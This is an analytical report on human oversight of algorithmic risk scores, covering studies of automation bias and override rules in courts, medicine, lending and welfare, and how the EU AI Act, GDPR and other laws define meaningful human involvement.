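Asking a judge for her own view before showing her the score is a remedy for blind agreement, because a judge who has already written "release" will notice if the score disagrees with her. RisCanvi, the Catalan prison tool, shows users the algorithm's assessment first. They press one button to confirm it or another to change it, so they never state a view of their own. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* argues that the assessment could act as an anchor, a starting point that people don't move far enough from, and reports that users agree with it 96.8% of the time.

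In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested three "cognitive forcing functions", steps that make people think before they accept an answer. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some participants immediately saw its suggestion and an explanation. Others had to answer first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it.

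| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing steps reduced agreement with wrong suggestions by a quarter (p = 0.003), but people without AI still did far better on those questions. Overall accuracy hardly changed, which suggests that the steps made people less accurate when the AI was right. The averages imply that accuracy in those cases was about 72% when people saw the suggestion at once and about 67% with a forcing step.

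Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how accurate the algorithm is. If people behaved the same way with an AI that was right 60% of the time, the forcing steps would raise their accuracy from about 46% to 51%. With an AI that was right 90% of the time, the steps would lower it from about 66% to 63%. These are rough figures from an online task where only a small bonus was at stake. Still, asking for people's views before showing them the score would probably help a court with a weak score more than a hospital with a strong one.

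The three steps did not differ detectably, so a button might work as well as a full first answer. Evidence from doctors also leaves open whether the person or the AI should give an opinion first. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial published this year by Everett and colleagues, in which doctors diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. Doctors working with the AI did not reliably outperform the AI alone in either case.

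Making a full first judgement takes time in every case, even when the score would not change the decision. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022) describes a way to use that judgement to decide when to show advice. Online participants predicted how defendants would behave if released before trial. A learned rule then showed them the algorithm's estimate only when it was likely to be more accurate than their own prediction. People whose first answer was probably better would see no advice, so it could not mislead them. But the rule must predict who is right, and it will sometimes withhold advice that a person needed.

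### Explanations that persuade when the answer is wrong

A good explanation would help people accept correct scores and reject wrong ones. In the 2024 meta-analysis, neither explanations nor confidence figures significantly changed how well people and AI performed together. In the 2026 analysis, people gained more from generative AI when it provided explanations (p = 0.002), but the experiments with explanations may also have differed from the others in other ways. In Jabbour and colleagues' study, highlighted X-rays did not reliably protect doctors from a biased model.

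Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, suggest why the average effect is small. They gave 46 doctors multiple-choice questions about skin disease. Each doctor answered alone, then saw an answer from CORA, a language-model system that cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. The doctors judged whether the citations supported CORA's answer and could then change their own. Over 736 decisions, their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

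When CORA was right and doctors had been wrong, they adopted its answer in 77% of cases if they thought a citation supported it, and in 34% if they didn't. When CORA was wrong and doctors had been right, they kept their own answer in only 8 of 23 cases if they thought a citation supported CORA, and in 23 of 25 if they didn't. Believing that a citation supported CORA was therefore associated with fewer mistaken overrides but more mistaken agreement.

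The doctors had good reason to take the citations seriously. CORA was right on 93% of the questions where most doctors thought a citation supported its answer, compared with 66% of the rest. The problem was the few cases where a source seemed to support a wrong answer. The researchers did not assign supportive citations at random, so those questions may have been harder in other ways, and 48 cases is a small sample.

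An institution can also show the facts behind a score instead of an argument for it. A judge who sees "pending charge: yes" can check for an error by asking whether the prosecutor has since dropped the charge. Showing the facts takes little extra work if the software already holds them. It won't help her if the inputs are all correct but the score leaves out something important.

Displayed confidence has a similar weakness. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial design in which 72 doctors assessed cases with ChatGPT-5.1. According to a copy of the trial's registration on the website Syfrah, the nudge combined a figure for the model's usual accuracy with a colour showing its confidence in each case. Such colours help a doctor decide where to look harder only if the model's errors are mostly in the cases it marks as doubtful.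 If the model is confident but wrong, the reassuring colour may lead her to check the case less carefully than she would have with no colour.

A risk score involves uncertainty about both the person and the estimate. A 40% chance of arrest already reflects that nobody knows what the defendant will do, but the 40% itself may also be unreliable, as the disagreements between the two admissions models showed. A range such as "30% to 50%" would convey this second uncertainty, though a judge could also use a wide range to justify a decision they already wanted to make.

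### Twenty hours of training

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested whether doctors trained in using AI still follow its wrong advice. All 44 doctors, recruited in Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, which newer models have since replaced. The researchers randomly assigned half the doctors to a group in which three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

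Doctors who received error-free AI recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning across six cases, while doctors whose recommendations contained errors in three of those cases scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors affected scores only in the cases that contained them, they lowered scores in those cases by about 28 points. Using the AI was optional, but about 70% of the doctors used it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

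Every doctor in the trial had taken the course, so we can't tell whether untrained doctors would have done worse. The trial shows only that a large problem remained after 20 hours of training. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) provides more hopeful evidence. Kahn and colleagues asked 236 cadets at West Point, the American military academy, to identify a target, gave them advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and let them change their answers. The cadets were less prone to over-trust the algorithm than 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries. West Point teaches cadets about AI, but it also selects them, and fewer than half of the cadets invited took part. The researchers acknowledge that they can't show that training made the difference.

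A course that only warned doctors about wrong AI answers could also make them ignore right ones. *AI Consilium* describes an earlier randomised trial by Goh and colleagues in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnoses, even though GPT-4 did well on the same cases by itself.

### Permission to adjust

People may disregard a score because they resent having no say in it. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found in a 2018 study that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm's forecasts if they could modify them, even slightly. An institution could therefore get staff to accept a score by letting them adjust it by a few points.

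In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) used the same forecasting task to study what people do when they are allowed to adjust recommendations. They asked 292 people, mostly students in Zurich, to predict how American pupils had ranked in a maths test, using nine facts about each pupil. Participants chose between recommendations from a statistical model and from another person, knowing that the two were equally accurate. When they had to accept the recommendation without changes, they chose the model 66% of the time. When they could adjust it freely, the share rose by seven percentage points.

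Participants' adjustments made the predictions slightly worse, raising the average error from 17.4 to 18.0 percentile ranks (p = 0.04). Participants were there to catch large errors, but they changed only 60% of the worst quarter of recommendations, which were off by at least 26 ranks, compared with 64% of the rest (p = 0.02). When they did change a recommendation, they moved it by an average of 9.6 ranks if it was in the worst quarter and 11.3 if it was not.

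This happened with human recommendations as well as the model's, so trust in machines can't fully explain it. A likelier reason is that participants had the same nine facts as the model. If a pupil with a weak profile did very well in the test, those facts would lead both the participant and the model to predict too low a score. A judge has a better chance of catching a large error if the evidence she hears in court includes something the score doesn't cover.

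A cap on adjustments, such as five ranks in either direction, would limit the damage from bad adjustments, but people could then correct only five ranks of a 26-rank error. When the decision is yes or no, a cap lets people change it only in cases near the threshold. If a court detains people with a risk above 20% and lets judges move the estimate by five percentage points, judges can change the decision only for people with scores between 15% and 25%. They could not release a defendant with a score of 60%, even if he had a broken leg that the score didn't take into account.

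### Feedback and planted errors

Sele and Chugunova gave participants no feedback on their predictions, because people who use algorithms at work often get none for a long time. Feedback could reduce both blind agreement and mistaken overrides, but it can also cause algorithm aversion. In Dietvorst and colleagues' original work, people who got no feedback were indifferent to the algorithm or preferred it. A caseworker who hears about every bad result will regularly see the score make mistakes, even if it predicts better than she does.

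As with lenders' overrides, results for groups of cases are more informative than results for single cases. Suppose a judge releases 50 people she thinks are safer than their scores suggest. The scores imply 20 arrests among them, and her estimates imply 10. If police later arrest 19, what she noticed added little to the scores. To make this comparison, the court would have to record her estimates and track what happened to each person, and it would learn nothing about the people she detained.

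An institution can plant errors to counter blind agreement without waiting for outcomes. It inserts a test case with a score it knows to be wrong and checks whether the decision-maker objects. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Planting errors might therefore keep people alert when they use a tool that rarely fails. But the experiments on doctors and radiologists used planted errors to measure over-reliance, and did not test whether planting them regularly reduces it.

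The tests must use invented people, or software must reveal the error before anyone acts on it. They also take up working time, and a few tests give only a rough estimate of how often one employee catches errors. If she catches 12 of 20 planted errors, her true rate could plausibly be from about 39% to 78%. If an office pools 200 tests and its employees catch 120 of the errors, the plausible range for their overall rate narrows to between 53% and 67%. The office should also plant scores that look surprising but are correct, because otherwise an employee could pass every test by rejecting anything unusual.

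### Which cases need a person at all?

If people with a score often do worse than the score alone, an institution might use them only in the cases where they help, as lenders with two cut-off scores try to do. In a 2025 working paper, Nikhil Agarwal, Alex Moehring and Alexander Wolitzky propose designing such arrangements with a sufficient-statistic approach, which means measuring only the few quantities on which a choice depends. For a risk score, these are how accurate the algorithm is at each level of confidence, and how accurate people are at the same level with and without its help. The institution does not need to know why people make mistakes.

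The table applies this logic to 1,000 invented cases.

| Algorithm's confidence | Cases | Algorithm alone | Person alone | Person with the score | Best arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 500 | 95% | 80% | 91% | Automate |
| Medium | 300 | 75% | 78% | 82% | Person sees the score |
| Low | 200 | 55% | 72% | 66% | Person doesn't see the score |

If a person with the score decided every case, 833 decisions would be correct. If every case were automated, 810 would be correct. Using the best arrangement in each row would raise the number to 865, and staff would handle only half the cases.

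To fill in such a table, an institution has to try each arrangement on comparable cases and find out which decisions were right. The figures may shift once the policy is in place. Staff who never see an easy case could lose their sense of what is normal, and they may work out that a missing score means the algorithm is unsure. Nobody would review the 25 wrong decisions among the automated cases unless the institution sent a random sample of those cases to a person. Some decisions, such as jailing someone, may require a person whatever the accuracy figures are.

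How much to automate also depends on how well people combine the score with their own evidence. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) proves that, in its model, people who combine the two perfectly always add something, so automation is never best. If they treat overlapping evidence as independent, as the radiologists did, automation becomes best once the AI is capable enough. If their information overlaps heavily with the AI's, automation becomes best as soon as the AI is better than they are.

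Dividing the task is one way to reduce the overlap. Only three of the experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis gave people and AI separate parts of a task, and their small average gain could be due to chance. In the 2026 analysis, dividing the labour was associated with better results relative to the better partner (p = 0.031), though again the experiments may have differed in other ways. The Colorado tool divided the task by scoring a family's history and leaving the team to assess the new allegation. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) models another possibility, in which an algorithm selects the facts of a case that a person should look at and the person interprets them.

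### Why harder overrides can backfire

Managers who worry about mistaken overrides often make overrides harder by requiring written reasons or a supervisor's approval. Suppose a tool recommends the right decision in 800 of 1,000 cases, and staff override 10% of the right recommendations and half of the wrong ones. A new approval rule then deters half of each kind of override. The table also shows the same rule with a better tool.

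| Tool's accuracy | Approval needed? | Mistaken overrides | Justified overrides | Right decisions | Adherence rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | No | 80 | 100 | 820 | 82% |
| 80% | Yes | 40 | 50 | 810 | 91% |
| 90% | No | 90 | 50 | 860 | 86% |
| 90% | Yes | 45 | 25 | 880 | 93% |

With the weaker tool, the rule prevents 40 mistakes and causes 50. With the better tool, it prevents 45 and causes 25. Adherence rises with both tools, so a manager who looked only at adherence would think the rule had worked each time.

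The rule works better if it mostly deters overrides that staff feel unsure about and those are usually the mistaken ones. With the weaker tool, a rule that stopped three-quarters of the mistaken overrides but only a quarter of the justified ones would raise the number of right decisions to 855. But staff can feel sure about an override even when their reason for it is poor, such as the out-of-state addresses that misled some bail judges.

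Making overrides harder can also increase or reduce fairness. Lee and colleagues cite a study of Allegheny County, where the algorithm alone would have produced a 20% gap between the shares of Black and white children investigated. Hotline workers' judgement narrowed that gap to 9%, so a rule that suppressed their overrides would have widened it. In Kentucky, where judges overrode lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants, the same rule might have made outcomes fairer.

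If staff must give written reasons only when they disagree with the score, agreeing is quicker, as it was for the judge who stopped reading the file. Asking for reasons in every case would remove this bias, but at three minutes each, 1,000 cases would take 50 hours. Institutions could save time by asking for reasons after every override and a random tenth of agreements, without telling staff beforehand which agreements will be chosen.

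### What an override audit must record

Most audits start from a list of overrides, so they can find mistaken overrides but not mistaken agreement. Chanda and colleagues could find both in their experiment because they recorded each doctor's answer before showing CORA's advice and knew the right answers. The table is calculated from their published counts.

| Doctor's first answer | CORA's answer | Cases | Doctor's final answer was right |
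|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 |
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |

Suppose a hospital had recorded only CORA's answers and the doctors' final answers. It would find 67 cases in which CORA was right and the doctor ended up wrong, and 31 in which the doctor was right to disagree. It might conclude that doctors override CORA too often and require approval for overrides. It could not see that in 17 of the cases where CORA was wrong, the doctor started with the right answer and gave it up. In the hospital's files, those cases would look the same as the 44 in which the doctor was wrong from the start.

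The full table also shows that CORA alone would have been right in 644 of the 736 cases (87.5%), while doctors who had its help were right in 82.6%. CORA improved the doctors' answers, but they would have scored higher by copying it. This is the usual pattern in the meta-analyses.

An audit that can detect both failures therefore needs the following for a random sample of all cases, including those in which the person agreed:

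- the score and recommendation as they appeared on the screen, with the version of the model
- the person's own judgement before she saw them
- every change to the inputs, with its time and the evidence for it
- the final decision, who made it, and the reason
- what happened afterwards, or an independent judgement of what the decision should have been

The record of inputs matters in systems like VioGén, where staff can change an answer instead of overriding the result. The independent judgement matters when the decision makes the outcome impossible to observe. Detention, for example, prevents anyone from seeing what the person would have done if released. Reviewers should use the file as it stood at the time, without seeing the score or the decision, because they may otherwise defer to them too. Having two reviewers per case would show how often experts disagree with each other, and therefore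 how much of the disagreement with the score should count as a mistake.

Recording a first judgement in every case would take a lot of staff time, but a random sample is enough to estimate how often staff change their minds and in which direction. The sample can mislead if staff know that a supervisor will compare their first answers with the score. They might write down a firm view and stick to it to look independent, or try to guess the score to look accurate. An office can weaken both motives by using the first answers only to judge the procedure, not individual performance.

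## What does the law require of human oversight, and can people meet it?

Many laws let institutions use algorithms for serious decisions as long as a person is involved. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) compares 41 laws, guidelines and documents about particular risk tools. Twenty restrict decisions that software makes alone, 14 stress that staff must be free to depart from the algorithm, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely. Green argues that people can't provide the protection these rules promise. The European Union's AI Act lists what an overseer must be able to do, which makes it a good test of that claim.

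### Article 14, duty by duty

The AI Act's most detailed rules apply to "high-risk" uses, which include credit assessment, recruitment and some kinds of policing. Some risk scores used for these purposes may still fall outside the Act. It covers software that infers how to produce its output, so a simple points table like the Public Safety Assessment's might not count as AI.

Article 14 mainly binds the provider, usually the company that makes the system. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The duties below apply "as appropriate and proportionate", so each is open to argument.

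Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits and monitor it for faults. One person can seldom do the monitoring. Suppose a caseworker handles 50 people whose estimated risk is 30%, so she expects 15 bad outcomes. If the true risk has risen to 40%, she will see about 20. But she would see 20 or more about 8% of the time even if the estimate were still correct, so she can't be sure anything is wrong. An office that pools 1,000 such cases would expect 300 bad outcomes but see about 400, which is too many to put down to chance.

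The provider must also enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, but people can know about a bias and still show it. In Qazi and colleagues' trial, wrong advice misled doctors even after they had taken a 20-hour course on AI. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the focus on providers neglects other causes of the bias, such as the context in which people work, and that the duty is hard to enforce. A regulator can check whether a warning appeared on the screen, but not whether an overseer had it in mind.

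Overseers must be able to interpret the output correctly. In Colorado, for example, a score of 15 out of 20 meant a 14% chance that a child would be removed from home. Someone who read it as a 75% chance would greatly overestimate the risk.

The Act also requires that an overseer be able to disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular situation. Spanish police officers can raise a VioGén risk level but not lower it. If VioGén counts as AI under the Act, this restriction seems hard to reconcile with the requirement, although the police could argue that it is proportionate because it protects victims.

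Finally, overseers must be able to stop the system safely, with a "stop" button or something similar. For a risk score, stopping means taking the number off the screen and deciding without it, so the institution needs staff who still know how. The fall in detection rates at the Polish colonoscopy centres suggests that staff may lose this skill.

Article 14 adds a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. Nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it, though national or EU law can lift this rule for police and border agencies. Separate confirmation matters because, as on a parole board, a second person who makes the same mistakes as the first will not catch them.

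### Who has to supply a competent person?

According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the organisation that uses the system, which the Act calls the deployer, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. It must also monitor the system, suspend its use if it appears to present a serious risk, and tell people that a high-risk system is helping to decide about them.

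"Support" could reasonably include enough time per case, but the Act sets no limit on caseloads and leaves deployers free to organise their own staff. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from a privacy professionals' association, reports that firms tend to point to an organisational chart as proof of oversight. Such a chart doesn't prove that the person it lists as responsible for a decision has read the file or that her manager tolerates disagreement.

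Deployers also depend on what providers tell them. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) draws on work with a bank on hiring software that uses another company's language model. The provider of such software may not get enough technical information about the model to show compliance with the Act. The employer then struggles to oversee a system that its supplier doesn't fully understand.

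None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act to postpone them until 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit assessment and recruitment, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other safety laws already cover. The National Law Review reports that the later date applies to many medical devices and that the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026.

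The high-risk rules are more lenient for systems already in use. If a lender introduces a scoring model before December 2027, the rules will apply to it only if the lender or its supplier later makes significant changes to the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes. The rules therefore give private firms a reason to keep an old model, even if a newer one would predict better or be easier to oversee.

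The Omnibus also weakened a general duty to train staff. Organisations previously had to ensure that employees who work with AI had enough "AI literacy", but now they only have to take measures to support its development. They must still assign competent overseers to high-risk systems.

### When a score is already the decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has restricted automated decisions since 2018. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), a website on constitutional law, Article 22 applies when a decision about a person is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation may still make such a decision if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. The person usually then has a right to ask for human intervention.

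The word "solely" seems to make the law easy to avoid. If a bank employee signs every refusal, the bank can claim that a person decided. The credit agency that calculated the score can claim that it made no decision.

The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) closed part of this gap in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency. A lender had turned down an applicant, who wanted to know how SCHUFA had scored her. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. It reasoned that treating the score as mere preparation would risk circumventing Article 22, in a passage that Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes. The court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so people don't have to object to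 be protected, as the law firm Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* explains.

The judges gave no percentage to define how strongly a lender must draw on a score. As Verfassungsblog notes, they relied on the German court's description, in which a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. That is evidence of adherence rather than influence, since underwriters might have refused nearly all the same applicants based on the rest of the file. Adherence may be enough for enforcement, because an applicant may be able to learn how often low scorers get loans but cannot find out what underwriters would have done without the score.

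The ruling also leaves lenders two ways to avoid Article 22. They can let underwriters weigh the score against other evidence, or they can have underwriters approve just enough low scorers that low scores no longer almost always lead to refusal, whether or not those approvals make sense.

In a second case, an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The explanation of such a decision must enable the person to understand and challenge it, according to the court's press release (CJEU, *Automated credit assessment*, 2025). The customer is entitled to learn "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data (quoted in datenschutz notizen, *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*). If the company believes this would reveal a trade secret, it must tell an authority or a court, which will balance the competing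 interests (MLex, *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says*, 2025).

A company can't satisfy this duty by sending a complex formula. The judgment suggests that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. The 24-year-old defendant at the start of this report, for example, might be told that his new-arrest score would have been lower without the pending charge. If the prosecutor had already dropped that charge, the defendant would probably spot the mistake sooner than a judge with a full schedule of hearings.

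This makes the person affected a second check on the score, and she has a strong reason to look for errors. But she has to act after the harm has begun, a weakness Green raises about rights to human review. Many people don't know they have such rights or lack the means to use them.

### Warnings, definitions and doctors in other countries

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use COMPAS risk scores in sentencing as long as the score did not determine the sentence. It also required reports that contain a score to warn judges about the tool's known problems. The court upheld Eric Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green argues that the ruling is incoherent, because there is no reason to use scores if they may only accompany sentences that judges would have reached anyway.

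Green's criticism is too strong as a general reading of the rule. A court can forbid judges to defer to a score and still let it influence the sentence. A score can shorten a sentence from five years to four without determining it, because the judge may also have weighed the offence and the defendant's age. But Green is right that the warnings give a judge little help. She can't tell which scores to doubt from a general statement that the tool may be wrong, and she could use that statement to justify departing from any of them.

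Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but rewrote Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the new version, a decision is solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement", and organisations must consider how much it relies on profiling. The Act also allows more automation. Unless a decision uses sensitive data, such as health records, an organisation can generally automate it if the person affected can find out about it, comment, contest it and ask for a human to intervene. This weakens people's protection from automation, but it also gives firms less reason to hire someone to rubber-stamp the results.

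California's privacy regulator defines involvement more precisely. Its rules on automated decision technology, which businesses must follow from January 2027, apply when software replaces or substantially replaces a human decision. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, review and analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A manager who approves a program's rejections of 300 job applicants an hour has 12 seconds for each, and would struggle to show that she had analysed anything. But a manager who read every application and then copied the program's answer every time would probably qualify, because the definition sets no standard for the quality of her decisions.

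Some American states have gone further for health insurance. Since January 2025, California has allowed only a licensed physician, or another professional competent in the clinical issues, to refuse care as medically unnecessary. An insurer's algorithm there must consider the patient's own medical history and can't rely only on data about groups. An Arizona law passed in 2025 requires a medical director to review each such refusal individually, use independent judgement and not rely solely on recommendations from any other source.

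These laws address the kind of practice alleged against Cigna, but neither sets a minimum time for a review, so an insurer could still give a doctor more claims than anyone could plausibly review. They also can't do much for patients like those suing UnitedHealth over nH Predict, because federal law governs Medicare Advantage and overrides most state rules about it.

### Green's case against relying on oversight

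Green mainly objects that these rules give people an unusually hard job. Agencies often adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to notice when it is wrong, which is harder than making the prediction themselves. He cites experiments in which people overrode good advice and accepted bad advice, and argues that neither explanations nor training fixes this.

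He also argues that weak oversight does harm, because it makes a flawed tool look safe. Austria's public employment service promoted a jobseeker classification algorithm as objective and precise, then answered critics by calling it a mere "second opinion" that staff would review. An agency can take credit for the algorithm when things go well and blame the employee when they don't.

He gives an example of such blame from Detroit, where police arrested an innocent Black man after a false facial-recognition match. The companies behind the system blamed the investigators, and so did the police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The investigators could have been more careful, but they had not chosen to use a tool with that record. This is close to Elish's "moral crumple zone", and the law helps put the employee there.

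The evidence since 2022 supports part of Green's argument. Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis supports it for tasks at which the AI was better than people, but not for tasks at which people were better. Green mentions the Allegheny County study as an exception, but the Dane County judge's decisions also compared well with the tool's recommendations.

Green also argues that some uses of algorithms are unjust even when the tool is accurate. Human oversight couldn't make these uses acceptable, even if it corrected every mistake the tool made. He puts police use of facial recognition in this category and thinks governments should ban it.

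### Proving that a tool belongs in the decision

Green doesn't want agencies to let algorithms decide without a person. He proposes that an agency justify an algorithm before using it, in a written report that the public or an elected body must approve. The agency must first rule out uses that violate basic rights. It then considers how much the decision depends on individual judgement and how far evidence shows that the algorithm is accurate, fair and open to inspection.

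| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | People decide, with the algorithm only where research shows a benefit | People decide without it |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | Mostly or entirely the algorithm | People decide, with the algorithm only where research shows a benefit |

If people and the algorithm will work together, the agency must test them together. Green suggests starting with laboratory experiments on members of the public, which are quick and cheap, and then testing the staff who would use the tool. The agency should adopt the tool only if decisions improve and people can provide the oversight expected of them. It should keep monitoring afterwards, for example by checking whether overrides differ by race.

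Green's example of an approval process is the one in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments must publish a report and get the council's consent before they use surveillance technology. A state or federal agency could publish its plan, take comments and respond to them, as American agencies already do with new regulations.

The proposal puts the burden of proof on the agency, and meeting it may be harder than it seems. The Dane County trial covered 1,891 arrests and could measure the change in mistakes only to within about five to seven percentage points. Shrinking a margin of six points to two would take nine times as many cases, or about 17,000. Few counties could run a trial that large. If agencies can't use a tool until it is proven, many helpful tools would be rejected along with the useless ones, and people would go on making decisions whose quality nobody had tested either.

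Laboratory tests would also miss much of what determines reliance. A volunteer with six cases and no manager won't face an adherence target, a queue of calls or a hostile headline. She could pass the test and then defer to the score at work, or fail it but do well at work when she has a full file and an experienced colleague. The monitoring Green proposes after adoption is therefore at least as important as the tests before it.

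### Oversight under stated conditions

Other scholars accept much of this evidence but think oversight can work if the law specifies the necessary conditions. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sarah Sterz and colleagues (2024) propose that the overseer must have enough power to affect the system and its results, enough access to the relevant facts, control over her own actions, and intentions that fit the role.

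The conditions help identify what has gone wrong in a particular office. In each of the following cases, more training would not help. A Polish caseworker who thought a profile was wrong but let it stand had the facts and perhaps lacked the power or the will to change it. A doctor with 1.2 seconds to review a claim would lack access to the facts, even with full authority to approve it. A judge who detains people mainly to protect her career has power and information but the wrong intentions.

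In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Johann Laux assumes that overseers will sometimes be incompetent or badly motivated. He points out that democracies limit officials' terms, make them give reasons and let others review what they do, rather than relying on them to be wise. He recommends similar measures for AI oversight, such as collective decisions, limited mandates and outside review. He also distinguishes overseers whose approval is part of making a decision from those who correct decisions afterwards, because the two roles need different safeguards.

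These positions share Green's view that adding a person is not enough. They differ mainly over what should happen when nobody knows whether the conditions hold. Green would keep the tool out until the agency produces evidence, while a defender of oversight could let the agency start using it and inspect it later. Inspecting later is riskier for decisions that are hard to undo, such as jailing someone or removing a child. It makes more sense for a tool that an agency can introduce in stages, with a comparison group and a date for deciding whether to keep it.

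### How could a regulator tell that a power to override is real?

Suppose a benefits agency must show a regulator that its staff can disregard, override or reverse a risk tool's output, as Article 14 requires. The agency shows the regulator an override button and a log in which staff overrode 3% of recommendations.

An unofficial compliance guide, *EU AI Act human oversight*, treats an override as defective if staff have to escalate it or if it isn't recorded. Recording overrides is sensible, but whether staff have to escalate them is a poor test of oversight by itself. Allegheny County's staff, who needed a supervisor's approval, overrode far more often than Polish caseworkers, who didn't. The 3% figure is also inconclusive. According to Green, official guidance in Europe and Britain treats near-constant agreement as a sign that a decision is really automated, but staff may agree because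 the tool is usually right.

The regulator needs to know how often staff initially disagreed with the tool, and she could find this out through an audit that records their first judgements. Suppose that in 1,000 sampled cases, staff initially disagreed with the tool in 150 and overrode it in 30 of those. In the other 120, either the tool's score changed their minds or something at work deterred them from overriding it.

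To find out which, the agency could randomly choose half of its staff and lift any requirements that might deter them from overriding, such as written reasons, a supervisor's approval or an adherence target. If those employees still override 3% of recommendations, the requirements were not holding them back. If they override 9%, the requirements were preventing two-thirds of the overrides that staff would otherwise make. The agency would need many employees for this, because a few unusually stubborn or timid ones could distort the comparison.

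Planted cases would also help, such as one in which the tool recommends stopping payments to an invented claimant because a database wrongly lists her as dead. Employees who miss the error may need more time or better information. Those who notice it but let the recommendation stand either have no real power to override it or don't believe they do. The regulator should also follow some overrides in real cases through to the payment, to see whether a manager or an overnight computer run reverses them. It should also check whether the employees who override most get worse appraisals.

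The Act's record-keeping rules would supply little of this. Deployers must keep a system's automatic logs for at least six months, but these won't contain a first judgement that nobody recorded or a target that a manager set by email. Six months is also too short to compare many overrides with what happened next. The Colorado score, for example, predicts removals over two years. However, the Act also requires a period "appropriate to the intended purpose", which gives a regulator grounds to demand longer retention.

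An agency could pass all these checks and still make worse decisions than it would without overrides. Kentucky's judges had real power to override recommendations, and they overrode lenient ones more often when the defendant was Black.
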